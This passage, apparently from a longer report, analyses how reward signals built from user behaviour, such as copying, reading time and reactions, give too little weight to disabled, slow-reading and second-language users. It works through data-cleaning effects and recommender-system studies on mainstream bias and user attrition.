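A company may train on the recorded behavior of both a screen-reader user who never moves the mouse and a second-language reader who seldom complains. The weight a group's preferences get is its share of the interactions multiplied by how differently its members behave when an answer is good and when it is bad. A training signal can therefore favor an answer that satisfies fewer people if their behavior differs more between good and bad answers.

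### Share times discrimination

Suppose an assistant can answer a certain kind of question in two ways, A and B. The company shows each version to a random sample of users, records whether they copy it, and trains the model toward the version they copy more often.

For each group of users, let *w* be its share of the logged interactions. Let *a* be the probability that a member copies an answer they are satisfied with, and *b* the probability that they copy one they are not satisfied with. If a fraction *s* of the group is satisfied with a version, the group copies it at a rate of

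*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b* = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*s*

The difference *a* − *b* is the signal's discrimination, J. Medical statisticians use the same measure, called Youden's index, to rate diagnostic tests. Copying reveals satisfaction perfectly when J is 1 and not at all when J is 0.

The *b* at the start of the formula is the same for both versions, so it cancels when the company compares them. Let *d* be the fraction of the group satisfied with A minus the fraction satisfied with B. Across all users, the copy rate for A then exceeds the copy rate for B by

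the sum over groups of *w* × J × *d*

The true difference in average satisfaction is the sum of *w* × *d*, with no factor of J. By using copying to measure satisfaction, the company has given each group an effective weight of *w* × J, probably without knowing any group's J.

Consider a large group with 95% of the interactions and a small group with 5%. The large group copies 15% of the answers it likes and 5% of those it doesn't, so its J is 0.10. The small group finds copying harder and does so 3% and 1% of the time, so its J is 0.02. The large group slightly prefers B, by 2 percentage points. The small group strongly prefers A, by 60 points. If the company shows each version 100,000 times, it can expect these results:

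| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Large group: satisfied | 66,500 | 68,400 |
| Large group: copies | 11,400 | 11,590 |
| Small group: satisfied | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Small group: copies | 130 | 70 |
| Everyone: satisfied | 70,500 | 69,400 |
| Everyone: copies | 11,530 | 11,660 |

Version A satisfies 1,100 more people than version B, or 1.1 percentage points, but B gets 130 more copies. In the formula, the large group contributes 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0019 in favor of B, and the small group contributes 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.0006 in favor of A, so B wins by 0.0013. The effective weight is 0.095 for the large group and 0.001 for the small group. The small group therefore has about 1% of the total weight, although it accounts for 5% of the interactions. A would win if the small group's J were above 0.064 instead of 0.02.

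Here the pooled signal gets even the average wrong. In the earlier example, 30 screen-reader users were outvoted on tables and lists, but the signal correctly showed which format more people accepted.

The company could find the problem if it knew who belonged to the small group. B's overall lead of 130 copies is about what chance might produce in a test of this size. The small group's difference, 130 copies of A against 70 of B, is more than four times what chance would typically produce. The small group's preference for A is therefore the best-supported finding in the data, but combining the groups hides it. With ten times as many showings, B's overall lead would be fairly reliable, and the company could be confident in the wrong choice.

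### What a low J can mean

Very different behavior can produce the same J. The small group's J was 0.02 because it copied 3% of good answers and 1% of bad ones. Its copies are informative, since a good answer is three times as likely to be copied as a bad one. Another group might copy 40% of good answers and 38% of bad ones, perhaps because its members paste answers, good or bad, into a program that reads text aloud. Its J is also 0.02, but each copy is almost no evidence that the answer was good.

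Both groups have the same effective weight, but learning the second group's preferences takes much more data. With a true preference of 60 points, the first group would have to see each version about 1,100 times, and the second about 13,000 times, before the difference in copying was twice the typical random variation. Methods that estimate feedback propensity can give the first group's rare copies more weight, but doing the same for the second group would mostly amplify noise.

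The formula also assumes that both versions go to the same mix of users. If they don't, *b* no longer cancels. Suppose the small group sees only A, is satisfied 80% of the time and copies 2.6% of its answers, while the large group sees only B, is satisfied 72% of the time and copies 12.2%. Judged by raw copy rates, B looks almost five times as good as A, even though A's users are satisfied more often. In the same way, a recommender could underrate articles that mainly attract people who seldom click, and a reward model could misjudge answers if it scores responses to different people's questions on one scale.

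The formula also assumes that the signal depends only on whether the user is satisfied. Meta's heart reactions violated this assumption, because people sent hearts to messages that said goodbye. The formula shows what happens to a group's preferences when the signal doesn't have this problem, so it is a best case in that respect.

### When J is zero or negative

A group's J is 0 if its members behave the same way whether they are satisfied or not. People who cannot make the long press needed to send a heart never send one, so their *a* and *b* are both 0. Their preferences have no effect on a reward based on hearts, however many of them use the product.

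J can also be 0 because everyone produces the signal. The 30-second rule can cause this at the slower of the two reading speeds compared earlier. Suppose satisfied users read all of a 150-word answer and dissatisfied users leave after 90 words. At 238 words a minute, satisfied users stay 38 seconds and dissatisfied users 23, so the rule separates them perfectly. At 139 words a minute, they stay 65 and 39 seconds, so everyone passes, *a* and *b* are both 1, and J is 0.

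*Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) suggests that if Bing's engineers chose a 30-second threshold for counting a search as successful with younger users in mind, it could overstate the satisfaction of older users who read more slowly. On a dashboard, these slower readers would appear to be the product's happiest users, with a success rate of 100%.

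Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the slower readers need one above 39 seconds and the faster readers need one of 38 or less. At 45 seconds, the rule works perfectly for the slower readers, but all the faster readers fail it. A company whose users are mostly fast readers would get better overall accuracy at 30 seconds and would have good reason to keep that threshold.

Slow users do not always lose weight in the reward. If the company rewards average reading time instead of applying a threshold, each reader's weight depends on how many seconds satisfaction adds. It adds 15 seconds for the faster readers and 26 for the slower ones, so each slower reader counts about 1.7 times as much. A group's J can also be unusually high. For example, switch users who accept only suggestions they are sure about might reveal more through each acceptance than other people do.

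A negative J means that the signal appears more often when people are dissatisfied, so the reward counts their preferences backwards. Suppose second-language readers copy 5% of the answers they understand easily and 20% of those they find difficult, because they paste the difficult ones into a translator. Their J is −0.15. Suppose also that they supply 5% of interactions and prefer a plainly written version A to version B by 40 points, while everyone else prefers A by 2 points and has a J of 0.10. The larger group adds 0.0019 in A's favor and the second-language readers subtract 0.0030, so the signal favors B even though both groups prefer A.

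These rates are hypothetical, but the example shows that misreading a minority's behavior can make the reward worse for the majority too. In this example, excluding the second-language readers' copies would give a better result for everyone, including those readers. Including a group's data helps the group only if the developer interprets it correctly.

### Share of interactions

A group that makes up 5% of a product's users may supply much less than 5% of its interactions. Someone who types by scanning an on-screen keyboard may need minutes to enter a question that a touch typist enters in seconds, and so can ask far fewer in an hour. People who stop using the product no longer contribute any interactions.

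A few heavy users can supply most of the data. In Chang and colleagues' experiment on mouse and eye movements, 27 of the 83 participants completed 80% of the tasks. A model trained on the experiment's data mostly learns how those 27 people read.

A group that is common in the population can be rare in the logs. After filtering, 86% of the Bing users in the audit were aged 35 to 74, and only 13% were 18 to 34. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that pooled measures of Bing's quality would therefore reflect older people's search topics and might overlook younger people's. They also give a hypothetical example with the ages reversed, in which users in their twenties make up 80% of the traffic, users over fifty make up 10%, and the older group asks most of the questions about retirement planning. The search engine could answer those questions badly with little effect on its average quality score.

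### Removal before training

Before training, engineers usually delete data that they think came from bots, careless users or recording errors. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that cleaning and transforming data takes 80–90% of the effort in a typical data science project. It warns that this cleaning can delete data from unusual people along with the errors.

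A common rule for removing outliers deletes any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Bigham and colleagues used it in their 2007 comparison of blind and sighted people's browsing, where it removed an average of 1.04% of the data for each measure. The rule did little harm there because half of the participants were blind, but it can delete much more of a group's data when that group is rare.

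In that study, sighted people took an average of 35 seconds to choose a search result, and blind people took 155. This example assumes that each group's times follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds for sighted people and 46 for blind people. If the groups are the same size, the cutoff is about 304 seconds and the rule deletes almost no searches. If blind people supply 5% of the data, the cutoff falls to about 144 seconds, and the rule deletes about 60% of their searches and hardly any of the sighted people's. Only 3% of all the data disappears, so an engineer might consider the deletion minor. The blind people whose searches remain are the fastest ones, and they may want different things from those whose searches were deleted.

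Time limits can also interact badly with other rules. Suppose a company deletes any visit longer than two minutes and counts the remaining visits of at least 30 seconds as successes. The slower reader needs almost three minutes to finish a useful 400-word answer, so the company deletes that visit. If the same reader gives up on a useless answer after 90 words, the visit counts as a success, so only the useless answer is rewarded.

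Some exclusions depend on what the recording equipment can detect. Chang and colleagues required participants to calibrate a webcam eye tracker with at least 70% accuracy. They also checked how much of each worker's gaze fell on the answers and how much of the text the worker had viewed. These checks flagged 39 of the 83 workers. The researchers then looked for weak or noncommittal summaries of the conversations and removed 24 workers, who had done 9.4% of the tasks, so at least 15 of the flagged workers stayed in.

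The checks make sense for finding people who were paid to read the answers and didn't. But a blind person listening to the answers would also fail the gaze checks, and someone with dyslexia or limited English might write a summary that looks careless. Judging by how they work, the checks would exclude such people. Reading the summaries before excluding anyone was a useful safeguard, but it would be hard to repeat for millions of users.

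The Bing audit began with two weeks of searches by US users in February 2016. Mehrotra and colleagues removed suspected bots, queries that people had not entered manually, and everyone over 74. They wanted to rule out different devices or ways of entering a query as the source of any differences between age groups. Each exclusion could remove disproportionately many disabled people. Disability is much more common in old age, and people with dyslexia report relying heavily on voice input and autocomplete, which may not count as manual entry.

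The team also predicted each person's age and gender from their search history and dropped anyone whose prediction did not match what they had told Microsoft. This removes people who lied about their age, but also people whose searches are unusual for their age. For example, the software might predict that a 28-year-old with severe arthritis who searches for joint pain, stair lifts and easy-grip cutlery is 70. After all the filters, the audit still had 4 million users and 32 million views of results pages, so the sample size would not have revealed that anyone was missing.

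Combining datasets can also remove people. Trewin and colleagues give the example of a system that matches photographs with fingerprints, which leaves out people without fingers because they have no fingerprint record. Similarly, a company that trains only on sessions with both text and mouse data would leave out people who use only the keyboard.

### Mistaken for bots

Bot filters check for behavior that few people produce, and some assistive technology produces it. Screen-reader users may never move the mouse, dictated text can arrive a paragraph at a time, and a switch user's letters may be more evenly timed than letters typed by hand usually are.

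The best-documented cases involve CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from bots. Google's "I'm not a robot" checkbox drew on mouse movements, keyboard navigation, cookies and other data about the visitor. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the web standards body W3C, reports that many people had found the checkbox no longer worked with keyboard navigation, which many users of assistive technology depend on. They got a traditional visual puzzle instead. Some who asked for the audio version were told that their computer might be sending automated queries, and could go no further.

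The W3C draft is five years old, and its evidence is limited. W3C's own tests on Google's demonstration page were generally successful, and the draft notes that private browsing and blocked cookies can also trigger the puzzles. Its reports describe people being refused entry to websites, so using them to predict what happens to training data requires a further inference.

That inference is reasonable, because a company can apply the same sort of detection to its logs. Google's later version, reCAPTCHA v3, scores visitors without asking them to do anything and lets each website decide how to handle an ambiguous score. A mistake at a login page frustrates someone, who may then complain, but people never find out if a company deletes their sessions from its training data.

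Removal reduces the effective weight of a group that already has a low J. In the first example, suppose filters delete 40% of the small group's interactions and 2% of the large group's. The small group's share of interactions falls from 5% to 3.1%, and its effective weight falls from about 1% of the total to about 0.6%.

### The outlier argument

Several accessibility researchers argue that collecting more data from disabled people cannot fully solve the problem, because disabled people differ from one another as well as from the majority. OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026) defines an outlier as a person whose data lies outside, or at the edge of, a model's training examples. On this view, many disabled people are outliers in different ways.

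Shari Trewin, then an accessibility researcher at IBM, explained in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) that machine learning finds patterns that recur across many examples, and a dataset may contain too few people with a given type and severity of disability to form a pattern. Developers often discard outliers as noise. If they keep the outliers, they need a more complex model, which may learn accidental details, so they tend to prefer a simpler model that predicts badly for unusual people.

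Trewin contrasts this with face analysis, where IBM's system had much higher error rates for Black women than for white men. IBM balanced its training data and cut the gap by a factor of about ten. It could do so because it knew which groups to balance. Disability has so many forms and degrees that a developer cannot easily collect a balanced dataset.

Jutta Treviranus, who founded the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, argues in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* (2024) that even with full proportional representation, "the machine will still side with the statistically average". She describes people's needs as a scatterplot with a dense center and points that grow farther apart toward the edges. According to *The Human Starburst*, an interview with her by This is HCD, she based this picture on asking people since 1979 what they need to thrive. About 80% of the answers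 cluster near the center and 20% are scattered. She collected the answers informally, so the figures are better as an illustration than as a measurement.

The weighting formula supports part of Trewin's claim. Proportional representation sets a group's *w* to its share of the population, and collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions leaves *w* unchanged. A 5% group can still be outweighed, and a low J still reduces its weight. More data only reduces random error, which can make a developer more certain of a result that is wrong for the group. Collecting extra data from the group raises its *w*, and Trewin recommends this where possible.

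Opposing preferences within a group can also cancel out. If half of a 5% group prefers A by 60 points and the other half prefers B by 60 points, the group's average preference is zero. For example, wide tables may be tedious for people who use screen readers but useful for people who find long paragraphs difficult. An analyst who looked only at "disabled users" would conclude that the format did not matter to them. Giving the combined group more weight would not help, because the opposing preferences would still cancel out.

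Fairness tests can miss this too. Trewin imagines 1,000 job applicants, 50 of them disabled, competing for 20 interviews. Five of the 50 use assistive technology that slows them down on an online test, and the selection software rejects all five for their long response times. If one of the other 45 disabled applicants gets an interview, the shortlist is 5% disabled, the same share as in the applicant pool, so the selection passes the fairness test.

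Treviranus's best-known example is a friend with cerebral palsy who pushes a wheelchair backwards with the feet. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, Treviranus (2017) predicted that automated vehicles would misunderstand people who move in such unexpected ways. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund's *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs* reports that when a researcher showed a driving model images of someone moving like this, the model did not recognize her as a person and indicated that the car should proceed, which would have meant hitting her. The organization calls this evidence anecdotal. It shows that the failure can happen, but not how often, and it involves recognizing people in images rather than learning from their clicks.

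The argument has recently entered policy. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a voluntary national standard, defines "statistical discrimination" as harm to people who are far from the average in the data, and states that proportional representation cannot fix it. Organizations that follow the standard must get disabled people's informed consent and give them access to an equivalent alternative before subjecting them to AI-assisted decisions. Treviranus chaired the committee that wrote the standard, so its wording isn't independent support for her view. Philippa Duell-Piening argues similarly in Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026) that representative data may be practically impossible to obtain for some small and varied subgroups, and that collecting more of it carries its own risks.

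AI models do not always favor the average. A language model can answer in Icelandic when someone writes in Icelandic, though very little of its training text is in that language. Large models can learn rare patterns that the simpler models Trewin had in mind could not have learned. Averaging happens when a system has to give everyone the same output, or when nothing in its input indicates that a user needs something different.

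The argument also applies less well to non-native readers. There are more than a billion of them, many share a first language, and their writing often shows that they are still learning. For example, a developer could collect plenty of data from Spanish speakers who read English slowly. These readers' main disadvantage is more likely to be a low or negative J than a lack of people like them.

### When no harm follows

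A group with almost no effective weight loses nothing if everyone wants the same thing. If A gives the correct dosage of a medicine and B gives the wrong one, *d* favors A in every group, and any signal with a positive J for some groups and a negative J for none will favor A. Groups probably agree on much of what makes an answer good. A company can sometimes create agreement, for instance by putting a one-sentence summary above a table so that screen-reader users can skip the table.

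A small group can lose out even when it likes the same changes as the large group. Both might like a faster assistant and better headings, but the small group might need the headings far more. If the company has time for only one improvement, the pooled signal could lead it to choose the wrong one.

If J is the same for every group and the filters remove the same fraction of each, effective weights match shares of interactions. The signal then ranks A and B by their true average satisfaction. In the first example, giving the small group a J of 0.10 would raise its contribution from 0.0006 to 0.0030, and A would win. This correction removes the measurement error, but a minority can still be outvoted when the weights are accurate, as the 30 screen-reader users were. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the minority loses and whether the company could have offered them something else.

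The conflict disappears if the model can tell the situations apart and answer each user differently. The small group's behavior then determines the answers it gets, and the large group's share no longer matters. Any positive J points in the right direction, given enough data. Meta's AI characters could learn to answer Hindi messages in Hindi, but a screen-reader user's question usually looks like anyone else's. Knowing who wrote a question may not help much either. When Chang and colleagues gave their preference model information about which of the five most active workers had made a judgment, the model either didn't use it or became less accurate.

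Learning each person's preferences from behavior alone can also take too long. When the small group's copying was rare but informative, one comparison between A and B took about 1,100 showings of each. A person who asked 20 relevant questions a day would need more than three months to provide that much data. With the noisier copying, it would take more than three and a half years. People with common needs can avoid the wait because the model can learn from others like them. The model has fewer people to learn from when someone's needs are rare, but that person can tell the assistant "no tables" in one message.

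## What recommender systems show about users outside the mainstream

Recommender systems learned from people's ratings, clicks and purchases long before chatbots did, and public datasets let researchers compare how well one system serves different groups. These comparisons are the best evidence on who gets worse service from a system trained on the combined behavior of all its users. Nearly all group users by age, gender, taste or activity, and very few look at disability.

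### Learning from similar users

Most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar histories. If 400 people loved the same ten films as Maya and also loved an eleventh, the system recommends the eleventh to her. Many versions learn a short list of numbers for each user and each film, then combine the two lists to predict what the user will choose. People with similar histories end up with similar numbers.

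Someone with unusual tastes has few close neighbors. If only four people share Maya's love of both silent comedies and Korean horror, one neighbor's odd choice can change her recommendations. The random error in an average of four people is ten times the error in an average of 400. The system can also draw on people who are less like her, but they will steer her toward films she doesn't want. As a result, a recommender tends to serve people with mainstream tastes better than others, which *Leave No User Behind* (Li, Urbano and Hanjalic, 2021) calls mainstream bias.

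Training adds to the problem because it usually minimizes the average error across all users. Li (2023) points out in *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* that a model can score well on average while serving a minority badly, as long as the majority's results are excellent. If the minority is 5% of users, cutting the majority's error by 0.05 improves the average as much as cutting the minority's error by 0.95.

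### Age, gender and country

Researchers usually measure a recommender's accuracy by hiding some of the items a person chose, having the system rank items for that person, and checking how close to the top the hidden ones appear. A common score is NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1.

An early pilot, *The demographics of cool*, found that several algorithms were more accurate for the dominant demographic groups. *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018) then found that accuracy differed by gender among people rating films on MovieLens and by age among Last.fm music listeners. Larger groups got more accurate recommendations only some of the time.

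In *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2022) repeated the analysis with a different algorithm on the same data, which covers about 359,000 Last.fm listeners and 6,040 MovieLens users. They found significant differences by both age and gender in both datasets. When they divided the Last.fm listeners into age groups of roughly equal size, accuracy fell steadily with age. Accuracy also tended to fall with age on MovieLens. Group size alone can't explain the MovieLens trend, because the youngest group, under-18s, was one of the smallest, with fewer than 4% of users.

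In both datasets, men outnumbered women and got more accurate recommendations. Last.fm listeners from countries with many users got better recommendations than those from countries with few, but accuracy did not rise in the same way with a country's GDP. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) cites further evidence of unequal service by language, gender, age and taste.

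Some of these gaps may reflect how much people use a service and how popular their choices are. Neophytou and colleagues found that these two factors strongly predicted recommendation accuracy and differed between demographic groups. But low use could also result from bad recommendations, since people have less reason to return to a service that suits them poorly.

Researchers tested the effect of the majority's data more directly by training algorithms once on Last.fm data from listeners of all ages and once on children's data alone, then comparing the recommendations that children got. Most of the algorithms matched children's favorite genres reasonably well even when trained on everyone. With some, the data from the young-adult majority made the recommendations less like what children preferred.

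That dataset is no longer available, so *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with films, books and a different set of music data. Some patterns held in all three domains, while others appeared in only one dataset. Children supplied 2.8% of the film ratings and 2.9% of the book interactions. In a separate experiment on Last.fm, tailoring a recommender to each age group improved results for every group up to age 18 and worsened them for adults.

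### Active and inactive users

A small group can also be the best served. *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared the most active 5% of Amazon customers with the other 95% in three product categories. For groceries, one neural-network recommender had an average NDCG of 0.68 for the active customers and 0.36 for the rest. All four algorithms tested showed large gaps in every category.

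In collaborative filtering, customers who buy more have more influence on the shared model because they supply more of the interactions it learns from.

The active customers scored almost twice as high as the rest on NDCG and almost three times as high on F1 (36% compared with 12.5%). F1 combines the share of recommended items that the person bought with the share of their purchases that the system recommended. It exaggerates the difference between the groups because the researchers hid about 10% of each customer's purchases, which is one item for a typical customer. Someone with one hidden purchase can score at most 18% on a list of ten recommendations, even if the system ranks that purchase first. NDCG largely adjusts for this.

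Li and colleagues reduced the gap by re-ranking. For each customer, their program picked ten items from a longer list the recommender had already produced. It maximized the total predicted preference while keeping the difference in quality between the groups below a limit. In the grocery example, NDCG rose from 0.36 to 0.39 for the less active customers and fell from 0.68 to 0.50 for the active ones. The overall average rose from 0.39 to 0.40 because the less active group was 19 times as large. If the less active customers had been only 5% of the total, the same changes would have lowered the average considerably.

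The result also depends on who counts as active. When the researchers grouped customers by their most expensive purchase instead of their number of purchases, the NDCG gap in the grocery example shrank from 32 percentage points to 13. *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), a reproduction of this work, likewise found that how well the re-ranking worked depended heavily on how the groups were defined.

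Inactive users and users with unusual tastes are different groups, though they overlap. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) found that more users than expected were both very active and fond of niche items. Their data was especially valuable for improving recommendations for both mainstream and niche users. Giving them more weight therefore need not make recommendations worse for the majority.

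### Unusual tastes

Li, Urbano and Hanjalic cite research in which music listeners outside the mainstream were likely to get the worst recommendations. When four subgroups of these listeners were compared, recommendations were more accurate for the subgroups more open to music the others liked. If an unusual listener's tastes overlap with other people's, the recommender can still learn from those people's choices.

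Unusual taste does not always lead to worse recommendations. Neophytou and colleagues gave each user a popularity score, the highest *p* for which *p*% of the user's items had attracted *p*% of other users. On MovieLens, people with more popular tastes got more accurate recommendations. On Last.fm, accuracy was high for users with the most and least popular tastes and lower for those in between. The researchers suspect that repeat listening explains the difference. A system can serve users with unusual taste reasonably well by suggesting artists they already play, but MovieLens users rate each film once, so the system has to recommend new ones.

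*Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) measured popularity bias separately for users with low, medium and high interest in popular items. The low-interest group did worst for films and anime but not for music on Last.fm, a similar exception that the paper also attributes to repeat listening.

Researchers who reproduced three studies of popularity bias, each from a different domain, traced the conflicting results to differences in data, algorithms, user groupings and evaluation methods. The evaluation methods accounted for much of the disagreement. A finding that niche users get worse recommendations may therefore not hold for another product, or even for the same data with a different test.

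### Remedies and their costs

Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, propose two causes of mainstream bias. The first, which they call discrepancy modeling, is that a shared model concentrates on patterns that suit the majority. Data from people with different tastes does not help predict a niche user's choices and may make the predictions worse. Niche users' data can also worsen predictions for mainstream users.

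The second cause is unsynchronized learning, where a model learns different users' tastes at different speeds. In one training run, accuracy peaked after about 60 passes through the data for the most mainstream fifth of users and after nearly 300 for the least mainstream fifth. An engineer who stops training when the majority's results are best stops too early for niche users, but training for longer can make the model overfit the majority.

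The researchers compared several remedies on film ratings, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews of CDs and vinyl. They scored each user by how much their choices overlapped with everyone else's, then divided the users into fifths. The table gives the average NDCG for the least and most mainstream fifths.

| Method | Films: least | Films: most | Yelp: least | Yelp: most | CDs: least | CDs: most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
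| No correction | 0.235 | 0.455 | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.110 | 0.160 |
| Cost-sensitive weighting | 0.245 | 0.453 | 0.070 | 0.133 | 0.113 | 0.153 |
| A local model for each user | 0.271 | 0.466 | 0.074 | 0.143 | 0.134 | 0.177 |
| Adaptive local learning | 0.275 | 0.473 | 0.077 | 0.151 | 0.139 | 0.201 |

Cost-sensitive weighting makes errors on niche users count for more during training. It raised accuracy for the least mainstream fifth of users by 2–4% and lowered it for the most mainstream fifth by 0.3–4%. All users still share one model, so improving its fit for one group can worsen it for another.

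Local learning gives different users different models. In one version, engineers train a model on everyone and then adjust a separate copy for each user, using data chosen to suit that user. This improved accuracy by 8–22% for the least mainstream fifth of users, and it also improved accuracy for the most mainstream fifth. The main drawback was the amount of computing required, since the film dataset alone needed 6,040 models.

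Pan and colleagues' method, adaptive local learning, combines predictions from 100 models, giving more weight for each user to the models that better predict that user's held-back choices. To account for different learning speeds, it also gives more weight in training to users whose predictions are still improving quickly. On all three datasets, every quintile of users did better than with no correction.

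Even so, the gap between the most and least mainstream users widened on Yelp and CDs, because the mainstream users gained more in absolute terms. Pan and colleagues aimed to raise accuracy for the worst-served users, not to equalize it across users. The method succeeded by that standard, but on two of the three datasets it would fail a fairness test based on the gap.

Dividing users into fifths can also hide how the very worst-served users fare. *Leave No User Behind* tested a recommender that learns from written reviews as well as ratings. The researchers changed the model so that it had to keep enough information about each user to reconstruct the text of their reviews, so that training could not discard what made them unusual. They then divided users by how badly the original model had predicted their ratings.

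In all three datasets, predictions improved for the middle 80% of users and got worse for the worst-served 10%. For Amazon videos, the typical error fell by about 0.03 stars for the middle group and rose by about 0.03 stars for the worst served. Li, Urbano and Hanjalic describe this as unfortunate but acceptable, because almost no system based on similar users could help people with such particular tastes. But if the aim is to help outliers, a method that makes predictions worse for the worst-served 10% fails many of them.

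Reviews were more useful for users outside the mainstream. Adding reviews to a recommender that used only ratings brought the largest improvements to the users whose ratings-only predictions had been worst. The researchers retrained the ratings-only model to check that this was not due to chance. When someone has few users with similar tastes, their own reviews can supply some of the missing information about their preferences.

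### When badly served users leave

The studies described so far compare users at a single point in time. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when a company keeps retraining a model on the users it still has. When the model serves a group badly, more of its members leave, so the group supplies a smaller share of the next round of data. The next model then fits the group less well, and more members leave. The paper gives non-native speakers as an example of a group at risk.

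For each group *k*, the number of users expected in the next round is

λₖ(t + 1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ(t)) + bₖ

Here λₖ(t) is the number of users in round t, and Rₖ(t) is their average loss, a measure of how badly the model serves them. The function ν converts that loss into the fraction who stay, and bₖ is the number of new users. The group's share of the training data is λₖ divided by the total for all groups.

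Suppose 900 majority users and 100 minority users join each month, and 90% of the majority but only 70% of the minority stay each month. If these rates hold, the size of each group settles at the number who join each month divided by the fraction who leave, which gives 9,000 majority users and 333 minority users. The minority is then 10% of the people who join but only 3.6% of users. If a model trained on that data serves the minority worse and only 60% of them stay each month, their share eventually falls to 2.7%.

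An imbalance can develop even between groups that start out equal. In one simulation, two groups began with the same number of users and similar accuracy. By chance, one group supplied slightly less data in some rounds, and each retraining increased the imbalance. After 500 rounds, that group supplied almost no data. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that equal treatment is unstable when improving the model for one group harms the other enough and users are sensitive enough to bad service.

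Their remedy, distributionally robust optimization, trains for the worst case instead of the average. It considers many ways of reweighting the training examples and reduces the highest average loss any of them produces. If a badly served group exists, some of these reweightings emphasize it, so the developer does not need to know who belongs to it. The developer only has to choose the smallest group to protect, as a share of all users.

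In practice, the developer sets a threshold η and trains the model to minimize the average of

max(loss − η, 0)²

With a threshold of 1, examples with losses of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 contribute 0, 0.25 and 4. The first example has no effect on training because its loss is below the threshold, and the third has the most. In the simulation with two equal groups, this weighting kept accuracy at about 80% for the group that ordinary training eventually failed.

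Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea on autocomplete. They trained simple word-prediction models on five mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, using both training methods. Paid workers each copied out ten tweets in one of the two dialects with suggestions from one model, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The test had 1,000 workers, 50 for each combination of mixture, training method and dialect.

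The researchers used these answers to simulate repeated rounds of retraining. For African-American English, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. Under the update rule, keeping 85% of users instead of 70% would eventually double the group's size.

This experiment is good evidence that worst-case training can improve service for a minority dialect, but the researchers simulated the feedback loop, and no users actually left a product. Workers copied assigned tweets, regardless of their own dialect, and their answers about whether they would continue were hypothetical.

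Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, studied real departures using about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. They counted users as having left after 30 inactive days in a row. Close to half of the users who mostly chose niche items left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular ones. The theory predicts this, but the result does not show that bad recommendations caused it. People with niche tastes might also leave because the catalog lacks the music they want.

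In their mathematical model, one group leaves entirely once the other group's share passes a threshold. Unlike Hashimoto and colleagues' model, theirs has no steady supply of new users to replace those who leave. In one simulation the threshold was about 35%, so a group could disappear even though it began as half of the users. In another, use by both groups rose at first, and then one group's use fell to zero. A short A/B test at the start would have made the recommender appear to suit both groups.

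When Shashidhar and colleagues fitted their model to the music data, it predicted that niche users would eventually leave. They found that making error rates more equal between the groups reduced the problem.

### Disabled users

There is much less recommender research on disabled people. *Personalized Recommendation of PoIs to People with Autism* (2020) describes a system that suggests places to visit. An autistic person might be interested in a science museum but find its noise distressing, so the system considers both the kinds of places people like and the sensory features they want to avoid. The researchers tested it with autistic and neurotypical users and concluded that combining the two was promising. They acknowledged that their data on places and users was limited, and that they had not yet checked their sensory questionnaire against the established one it was based on.

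The system asks people about their aversions instead of inferring them from behavior. A log might record that someone spent an hour in a crowded market, but not that the noise made them miserable. Collaborative filtering could then recommend another crowded market.

The study of 25 blind shoppers described earlier recorded how they moved around shopping sites but didn't measure whether the sites' recommendations suited them. The standard research datasets don't record disability. MovieLens records age, gender and occupation, and the Last.fm data records age, gender and country. Applying the findings above to disabled users is therefore an inference, stronger in some cases than in others.

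The comparison between disabled users and people with niche tastes is strongest when a disability affects what someone wants. A blind viewer may choose films with good audio description, whatever their genre. If the system has no data on audio description, the viewer's history looks like a strange mixture of thrillers, romances and cartoons. As with niche tastes, few other users have a similar history.

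The results on activity probably also apply to people who use a product less because operating it takes them longer, such as switch users. The public datasets may understate this problem because they leave out the least active people. The Amazon data includes only customers with at least five purchases, and Neophytou and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of Last.fm users who had listened to 40 or fewer artists.

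The departure model applies only if people can leave. Screen-reader users may stay with a poor shopping app because the alternatives are even harder to use. Their share of the data would then hold steady, and a company watching retention would see no sign that the app served them poorly.

The evidence is weakest for people whose behavior the system misreads, because these studies treat a recorded choice as a real preference. If a blind shopper opens several links just to find out what they are, a recommender may match her with people who wanted those products. It could still get a high NDCG by predicting which links she will open next, and giving her data more weight would then strengthen the mistake.

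Worst-case training can miss people who give no feedback at all. Suppose a developer uses it to train a reward model that predicts hearts on a chatbot's answers, and one user cannot make the long press needed to send a heart. The model can learn to always correctly predict "no heart" for this user. The loss on this user's examples is then close to zero, so the method ignores them, however bad the answers were.

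## How to tell worse service from different behavior

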